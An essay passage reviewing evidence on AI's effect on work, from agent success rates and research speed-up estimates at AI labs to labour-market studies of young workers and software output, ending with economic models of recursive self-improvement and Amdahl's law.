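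Benjamin Todd extrapolates from these figures that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is striking, and any curve fitted to it soon reaches 100%. But "leading" here means doing delegated work under supervision. Even if Claude led every task, people would still be supervising all of them, and the measure could not track further progress towards automation.

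The largest estimates come from employees themselves. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, those who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little thought into them and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor.

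The gap between 12 and 1.9 may exist because people who answer 12 are thinking mainly of the work that AI sped up most. If AI made half of a job 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would take 54% of the original time and go about 1.8 times as fast. The developers in METR's 2025 trial made a worse error, believing that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

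In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it, an objection that now looks well founded.

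These estimates matter for Anthropic because it has promised stronger security and closer monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR later calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was therefore literally true, but METR says the report as a whole understated the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in the latest filing for its stock market listing that it has now crossed the factor-of-two threshold.

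On METR's central estimates, Anthropic is moving nearly twice as fast as it did a year ago, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga describes the August report as comparing Anthropic's speed with what it would be without AI, while Rodriguez describes it as comparing the company's speed with a year earlier. Some of the apparent contradiction between August and November could therefore come from the wording.

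### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, publishes how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks were real assignments, with ambiguities and broken tools, and the agents that succeeded did so without help.

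Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, which could bias the success rate in either direction. People learn what agents are bad at and stop assigning those tasks, which raises the rate without any improvement in the model. They also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which lowers it. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. OpenAI had found in September that the tasks were becoming longer and higher-level, which suggests that the models may have improved more than the rates show.

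In the September version of the study, an AI classifier read the records of each session, estimated how long the task would have taken a person, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true result it could determine. That probably excluded a disproportionate number of open-ended tasks, because it is hard to tell whether an agent got those right.

An AI judge may also pass too much work. When the Center for AI Safety tried one on freelance projects, it passed two to three times as many deliverables as human evaluators did. If OpenAI's classifier overcounted successes by as much, the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would be between 15% and 23%. That range is probably too low, because a training run that crashes leaves clearer evidence than a badly made 3D model. OpenAI has also revised its method since then, but its success rates still depend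 on an AI's assessment of another AI's work.

Success depends more on the kind of work than on its length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Russian technology site iXBT adds, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested. For broader categories, TechRadar lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. The highest of these rates is about three times the lowest, whereas in October success fell only from 46% to 35% when tasks were twice as long.

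This is jagged capability within a single occupation. It can be consistent with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent may manage some tasks that would take a person days but fail, unaided, at most tasks that would take an afternoon. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

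OpenAI's researchers are using agents more and more. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, as much as many skilled people earn in a year. Agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures show that researchers find agents worth running when their employer pays, but they also include any useless work the agents do.

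OpenAI tried to estimate the value of frontier coding agents by asking 101 employees what they would give up to keep them for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This figure rests on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but it is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the 12 in the Slack polls. People seem to give more sober estimates when asked what they would give up.

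In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. These researchers already consider AI a better assistant than a person. The question didn't cover how the engineer might develop over time, and it was about a job in which someone else sets the direction.

### From success rates to time horizons

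Two success rates at two task lengths are just enough to fit METR's curve, in which k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This rough calculation places each group of tasks at the geometric middle of its range, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer. In March the odds of success were 0.30 and 0.15, so doubling the length halved the odds and k was 1.0. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a k of 0.66.

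| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | summer 2027 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2034 |

The same data can therefore suggest either rapid growth or near stagnation. Agents improved about two and a half times in seven months for a researcher who checks everything and throws away half of it, but they barely improved for one who wants to hand over a task without checking the result. The reason is the lower k. Agents got much better at long tasks and only somewhat better at shorter ones, which flattened the curve, so tasks must be shortened by more to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%.

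The 80% row is very sensitive to small errors because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October rates were 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes. If they were 44% and 37%, it would be under four minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.6 and 2.6 hours in both cases. An automatic judge could easily be off by two percentage points, so these figures cannot show whether the 80% horizon grew quickly, slowly or not at all.

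Impossible tasks distort the 80% row as well. Some requests are too vague for anyone to satisfy, and some fail because a tool breaks. If this is true of one task in ten, whatever its length, an agent that completes 46% of all tasks completes 51% of the possible ones, and 35% becomes 39%. On the possible tasks, the 80% horizon rises from 15 minutes in March to 26 minutes in October, doubling about every nine months, and would reach 8 hours in early 2030 rather than 2034. If one request in five were impossible, no agent, however capable, could complete more than 80% of all requests.

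### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam makes the best-known argument from these data. He finds that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By his account, benchmark-based estimates of this 80% horizon are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the gap is growing.

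Naam's figure of 16 minutes matches the one in the table, but partly by accident, since the table includes no adjustment. His figure deserves more weight because he uses OpenAI's monthly data rather than two averages. Google has published data for only one period, so growth there can't be estimated.

Naam compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours, which is 33 times as long, and Google's nine minutes with one of 6.2 hours, which is 41 times as long. METR has not measured either of these longer horizons. They come from the rule of thumb that five index points double the horizon. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The companies' autumn models are presumably stronger than Mythos Preview was, so the real gap is probably bigger than this, but about half of the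 33-fold gap at OpenAI rests on extrapolation.

The gap also shrinks at lower reliability. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about four times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for later models, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI at 50% is about 35 hours, which is 16 times the 2.2 hours in the table. The gap also doesn't widen much at 50%. Over seven months, a benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for OpenAI's own tasks, so the gap grows by less than a third. At 80%, the gap grows by a factor of 2.6, which fits Naam's claim but depends on the fragile row of the table.

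Much of the remaining gap may come from whose time is being measured. METR times newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as specialists. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own researchers would take, a two-hour task there could be a 20-hour task on METR's scale. A full tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 3-fold at 80% reliability, and from 16-fold to under 2-fold at 50%. Naam acknowledges this and replies that the gaps are more than tenfold. They are, but the correction would leave a much smaller discrepancy of one or two doublings. OpenAI has not said clearly enough whose time it estimates, so no one can tell how much of the correction to apply.

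METR uses tidy tasks, which probably explains some of the rest of the gap. Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project had warned of such a gap. His argument is strongest against those who read a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI today. A manager who relied on an index score and expected AI to do 8-hour tasks reliably would be badly disappointed.

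It is a weaker argument about the future, because a constant gap only delays the milestones, and at 50% success, growth on OpenAI's own tasks is almost as fast as on the benchmarks. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months from 2.2 hours, it would reach a work-month in spring 2029 and a work-year in late 2030, about two years later than the benchmark trend gives but still within five years. The 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is more relevant to whether AI will replace people rather than assist them, and OpenAI's evidence on that is less encouraging and much less certain. A year of monthly data on short tasks, with human checks on the classifier, would help more than further argument about the charts.

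### Where the ideas come from

Success rates on tasks don't measure AI's role in choosing the tasks. OpenAI asked its researchers whether people or AI had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of the ideas and said AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

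The interviews cover few people, who may not remember exactly how an idea arose and have some reason to claim credit for it. Even so, the interviews are consistent with OpenAI's measurement from January to August, when high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what its agents wrote. Researchers also complain that agents lack taste in choosing research directions and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone uses much compute on it. One pretraining specialist thought they were still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

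## Records from employers and the labour market

Ordinary employers adopt new models later than the companies that build them, so their records show the effects later, but they cover almost every kind of job and many millions of people. If task automation were turning into replacement, employment would fall in the occupations AI handles best while output in those occupations held steady or grew. Experienced workers would lose jobs as well as beginners, and some of the saved wages would become profit. The clearest change up to the middle of 2026 is much narrower, with employers in some countries hiring fewer people in their early twenties for certain jobs.

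### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with over 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, using ratings of how easily a language model could automate each occupation's tasks.

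They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. But for workers aged 22 to 25 it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure compares these two changes:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

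Although the gap is 19%, the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms fell by only 1.9%. At the start, about 57 of every 100 worked in exposed occupations and 43 in the rest. If four of those jobs had moved from exposed occupations to the rest, for a split of 53 and 47, the same formula would give a gap of 15% with no jobs lost. Some of the gap could therefore come from young people starting out in different occupations. That can't explain everything, because total employment fell for this age group while it grew for every older one, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

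Two details are consistent with automation. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as a helper. The gap also appears at the age when workers rely most on textbook knowledge and least on experience. But employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not dismissing them faster than others, and base pay has hardly been affected. Firms seem to be giving beginners' tasks to AI while keeping experienced workers, which is still a long way from replacing an occupation.

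Other causes could produce the same pattern, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for several of them when estimating the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The figures below are for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjustment | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
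| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

With all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3, so the data are consistent with a large effect or none. Of these, the adjustment for the share of graduates matters most, but it is hard to interpret. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect along with the effects of everything else that has hurt graduates.

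The gap is also larger among ADP's customers than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the patterns descriptive and says it isn't yet clear how much of the gap AI caused.

### Remote work as the rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have been blaming AI for the effects of working from home. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that includes only AI exposure will partly measure the effect of remote work.

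Taken separately, an occupation's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work predict the fall in junior hiring about equally well. For either measure, a difference of two standard deviations, from well below average to well above it, goes with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. For example, compared with carpentry, about one in 20 new hires in financial analysis has shifted from a junior to a senior worker. When both measures are in the same model, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and often becomes indistinguishable from zero.

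The proposed explanation is that beginners need supervision and learn by being near colleagues, and both are harder remotely. Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022, and found that their junior hiring later fell by similar amounts.

The timing helps their case. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of hires in the four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level at the release, so AI can't have caused that part of the decline.

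AI could still have caused the later decline. Remote work spread mostly in 2020 and 2021, so it could explain why the gap at ADP's customers kept widening until mid-2026 only if its effects were long delayed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their estimate fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Their study counts young employees at US firms, while Lambert and Schindler's measures the junior share of new hires in four countries, with data ending in 2025. Remote work probably started the decline in junior hiring, and AI may well have added to it since. Lambert and Schindler say that their evidence doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

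### The summer and autumn of 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment when the class of 2026 left university. A spike would be expected if employers had stopped hiring beginners altogether. The paper uses the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when graduate unemployment is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. It compares graduates aged 22 to 25 with the same group in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant increase relative to these groups. Both results held after counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

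The household survey includes few recent graduates in any one month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. It also counts a graduate who works in a café as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026, when unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% and underemployment, which includes jobs that don't normally need a degree, was 42%. A shift of graduates into less suitable jobs that are less exposed to AI would be consistent with both the payroll gap and the lack of a spike in unemployment. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out, and AI is unlikely to have caused that.

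Results from other countries are mixed. On 9 November, Germany's ifo Institute reported that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) adds that over the same period total employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and shrank by 6.4% in the least exposed, the opposite of what would happen if AI were replacing workers in general.

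Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people in the 27 member states up to 2025. Hiring rates fell by 11% for people aged 15 to 29 and by 13% for those aged 30 to 49. Eurofound grouped occupations by how much workers use AI, whereas ifo used what AI could do, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Canada's data, which run to August 2026, suggest the opposite of Germany's. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for people. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggle to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

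### From lines of code to software that people use

Employment could stay level while each worker produced far more, which might be an early stage of replacement. Software development is the best place to look for this, because developers' tools record almost everything they do.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief in June 2025 set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, bundles of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them to a program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

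The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Comparing each developer before and after adopting AI, and with colleagues in the same month, gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. The developers don't seem to have reached the goal by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

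Code review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and people commented on only 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses hidden faults and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also did not measure what the added code was worth.

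In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains at stages of software production closer to the customer. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

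| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted 180% increase in coding activity refers to commits, while releases rose by 30%. An employer who judged by lines of code might conclude that one developer could now do the work of 17 and that 94% of the staff were unnecessary, but the employer would still need 77% of them to produce as many releases as before.

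Simple arithmetic can account for a drop this large. Suppose writing code is a quarter of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating. If AI makes the writing 17.3 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job goes 1/(0.75 + 0.25/17.3), or 1.3 times, as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would go only 1.33 times as fast. In practice, the extra code also slows the other steps, as the reviewers at He and colleagues' company found. Some of the extra lines are probably not worth having, because a developer who can write code with little effort will try ideas she would previously have dropped.

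The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps accelerated sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and rose more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow on any of these sites or on SourceForge, the only other site in the study. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are bad or people just haven't found them.

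Downloads are a hard test to pass, though, because people have limited time for apps, and even many excellent new ones might not raise total use. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where a tool with ten users can be very valuable. The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 is better evidence of bottlenecks than the flat downloads, because releases don't depend on how much time users have.

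### How many firms use AI, and what they gain

In September 2023, 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. By the summer of 2026, the figure was 22%. Some of that increase may be due to the Bureau changing the wording of its question in November 2025. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at that rate, half of firms will use it around the end of 2029.

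The survey counts firms rather than workers, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank. Individual workers have adopted AI much faster than firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of US workers use it. An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without changing how the firm operates, but to replace her, the firm would have to redesign the work around the AI and make someone else responsible for the result.

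In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were extending AI agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. If AI were replacing large numbers of workers, more firms would probably notice the savings. However, the figure depends on executives' impressions and doesn't distinguish a tiny effect from a huge one. Competition can also force companies to pass savings on to customers, so AI could replace many people without raising profits much.

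### Radiologists and software engineers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that software would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), in Works in Progress, reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025 and average pay reached $520,000, up 48% in a decade. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than when Hinton made his prediction.

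Software has become good at reading many kinds of scan, and US regulators have cleared hundreds of these products. But most of them look for one or a few conditions, and their accuracy often drops on images from a different hospital. Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and much of the rest dealing with other doctors, patients and trainees. If AI did all the reading instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by a smaller factor, and cheaper, faster scans tend to increase demand.

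Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes what happened to image analysis, but his advice was about radiology as an occupation. Radiology is a weaker guide to what a general system would do, because software that only reads scans could not do the other 64% of the job.

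Software engineering is a harder test of the claim that occupations are safe, because AI now writes nearly all the code in some places. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests the firm labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Yet total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while pull requests per active developer grew 2.09-fold, so the number of people contributing code grew about 1.5-fold. Some of them may have been managers who had previously written little code, but there is no sign that the company needed fewer people.

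Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, which explains how this can happen. When executing, or writing the code, costs almost nothing, firms attempt more projects, and each project still needs someone to work out what the customer needs and answer for the program when it fails. On this account, even a share of AI-written code near 100% doesn't show how many engineers a firm needs.

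Their explanation fits the record so far, but the claim in their title that AI won't replace software engineers goes beyond it. Review is part of delivering, and He and colleagues found that people withdrew from it within a year, with no visible jump in reversals. The outer parts of the job may therefore be easier to automate than they looked. Beginners have already felt some effect. According to *The Capability Transfer*, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its late-2022 peak by September 2025.

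### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a general version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and by "normal" they mean that it will change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change, which takes decades. A better model has to become a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and then firms, professions and laws have to adapt. Improving the models does little to speed up that final step.

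Their standard example is the electric factory. Owners who only swapped the steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once firms had rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous, because people will want a long record of safe use before they hand over control. They also expect many jobs to turn into specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

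Most of the employment and output data fit this thesis, as does managers' reluctance. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for AI autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to give up control to AI.

The main reply is that the same data also fit the opposite view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that today's models need a lot of work to fit into a business, whereas a later system could join a company like a new remote employee, reading the documents, attending the meetings and learning how the firm works by itself. Employers might then skip most of the slow reorganisation, and the economic effect could come suddenly. Until such a system exists, someone who expects replacement in 2028 should expect the labour statistics of 2026 to look roughly as they do.

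This reply is sound, because a firm may keep hiring until AI can do the last part of a job and then stop. Steady employment before that point is weak evidence of what happens after it. Demand for horses, for example, grew for decades while railways spread, and collapsed only after the car arrived. But the reply also means that current labour data cannot test the prediction, so the case for a jump depends on evidence about capabilities.

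The records do provide evidence on one part of the disagreement, which is how quickly firms use what AI can already do. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though less strongly than the history of electricity does. The company in He and colleagues' study was eager to use AI and put no limit on spending. It took ten months to double its pull requests, and AI wrote most of its code within a year. That is far faster than the 40 years electricity took, but it is probably close to the fastest an existing firm can manage. In older parts of the company's code, the gain was only about 12% and statistically uncertain.

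New firms could adopt AI faster, because they have no old organisation to rebuild. The payroll data are poorly suited to detecting this, because the main ADP sample consists of firms that operated throughout the period. The results held up when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave, but they warn that ADP's customers may not fully reflect new businesses. Missing new firms could hide new jobs as well as losses. If someone founded an accounting firm in 2026 with five people and several hundred AI agents, it would appear in the ADP sample mainly as slower hiring at the older firms whose clients it took. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses US employment by age of firm since 1978, argues that job losses from new technology appear in the data before the jobs it creates.

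## Economic models of self-improvement and bottlenecks

Labour records can't rule out a sudden jump from assistance to replacement, and most people who predict one expect it to start in AI research. The idea is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one. He concluded, in a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reproduces, that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that people would hand all problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer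 need to work.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes more than the modern one. He started with a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity. Such a machine can already do all cognitive work, so in his version AI is able to replace people before the explosion begins. The modern version starts with AI that can do only AI research and relies on the explosion to produce its other abilities. This leads quickly to general replacement only if the automated researchers find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find, and if their work makes AI better at more than AI research.

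People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists writers who apply it to any feedback from AI to its own development, and others who reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research done without people. Some economists now ask the narrower question of whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

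### The returns to research

The usual starting point is a model of technological growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software. If new methods halve the computation needed for a given result, A doubles. Let L be the amount of research going on. Then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, A still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year.

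Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L equals C · A, where C is computing power. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

which rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if it is smaller. The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/β. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research to date, doubles once.

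Suppose software is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before (2^(1/1.2)). But twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and therefore 1.35 times as long.

| Round | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
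| Second doubling | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| Third doubling | 4.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Time to an eightfold gain | 16 months | 25 months |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 38 months if r is 1.2 and almost 27 years if it is 0.7. With r at 1.2, the formula gives an infinite software level after 55 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a result as a sign that the model must fail before then, much as exponential growth usually turns out to be the start of an S-curve.

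Progress by 2031 depends on the initial jump in research speed as well as on r. A company that automated its research might suddenly have far more researchers than it ever employed. If that made research ten times as fast from the first day, a thousandfold gain would take 32 months even with r at 0.7, which is less time than it would take with r at 1.2 and no initial jump. So even an acceleration that fades could change a great deal in a few years.

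The model also includes only how many AI researchers a company can run, not how intelligent they are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls it a model of a labour explosion and something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Published estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns (r) for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They found a substantial probability that r is above 1, but their estimates fell on both sides of 1, with very large uncertainty. They attribute this uncertainty to a lack of good data on the inputs and outputs of AI research.

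A rougher way to estimate r, while research effort grows exponentially, is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that effort has tripled each year, because staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. It also collects estimates of software progress. The table shows the wide range of r values calculated from these estimates and from the factor of 6 in Ho and colleagues' work on the Epoch index.

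| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All methods, from the Epoch index | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The pretraining rows leave out advances in reinforcement learning and other later training stages, so the lower half of the table is probably more relevant here. But the assumption about effort may be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing fivefold a year and software threefold, r is about 0.7.

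The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these already use 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double their efficiency.

### How long each generation takes

In the equations, better software speeds up research immediately, but a real company first has to train, test and deploy a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore includes this delay as a separate factor, alongside the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further gains.

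If the delay between generations never shrinks, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves this and also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For instance, if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, then log A grows exponentially. Such growth would look explosive to anyone living through it, even without a mathematical singularity.

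But the delay would matter before then. In the example where r is 1.2, the thirteenth doubling takes six weeks. If each generation takes three months to train and test, the AI researchers in use at that point are about two doublings behind the best software.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training a system from scratch takes months but see possible ways around this delay. Better algorithms have historically made training runs more efficient, so they think developers could keep shortening them. However, a company can use a doubling of efficiency to train the same model in half the time or to put twice as much effective computation into a better one, but it can't do both in full.

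### Amdahl's law

So far AI has done all the research. When it does only part, the rest limits the gain. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

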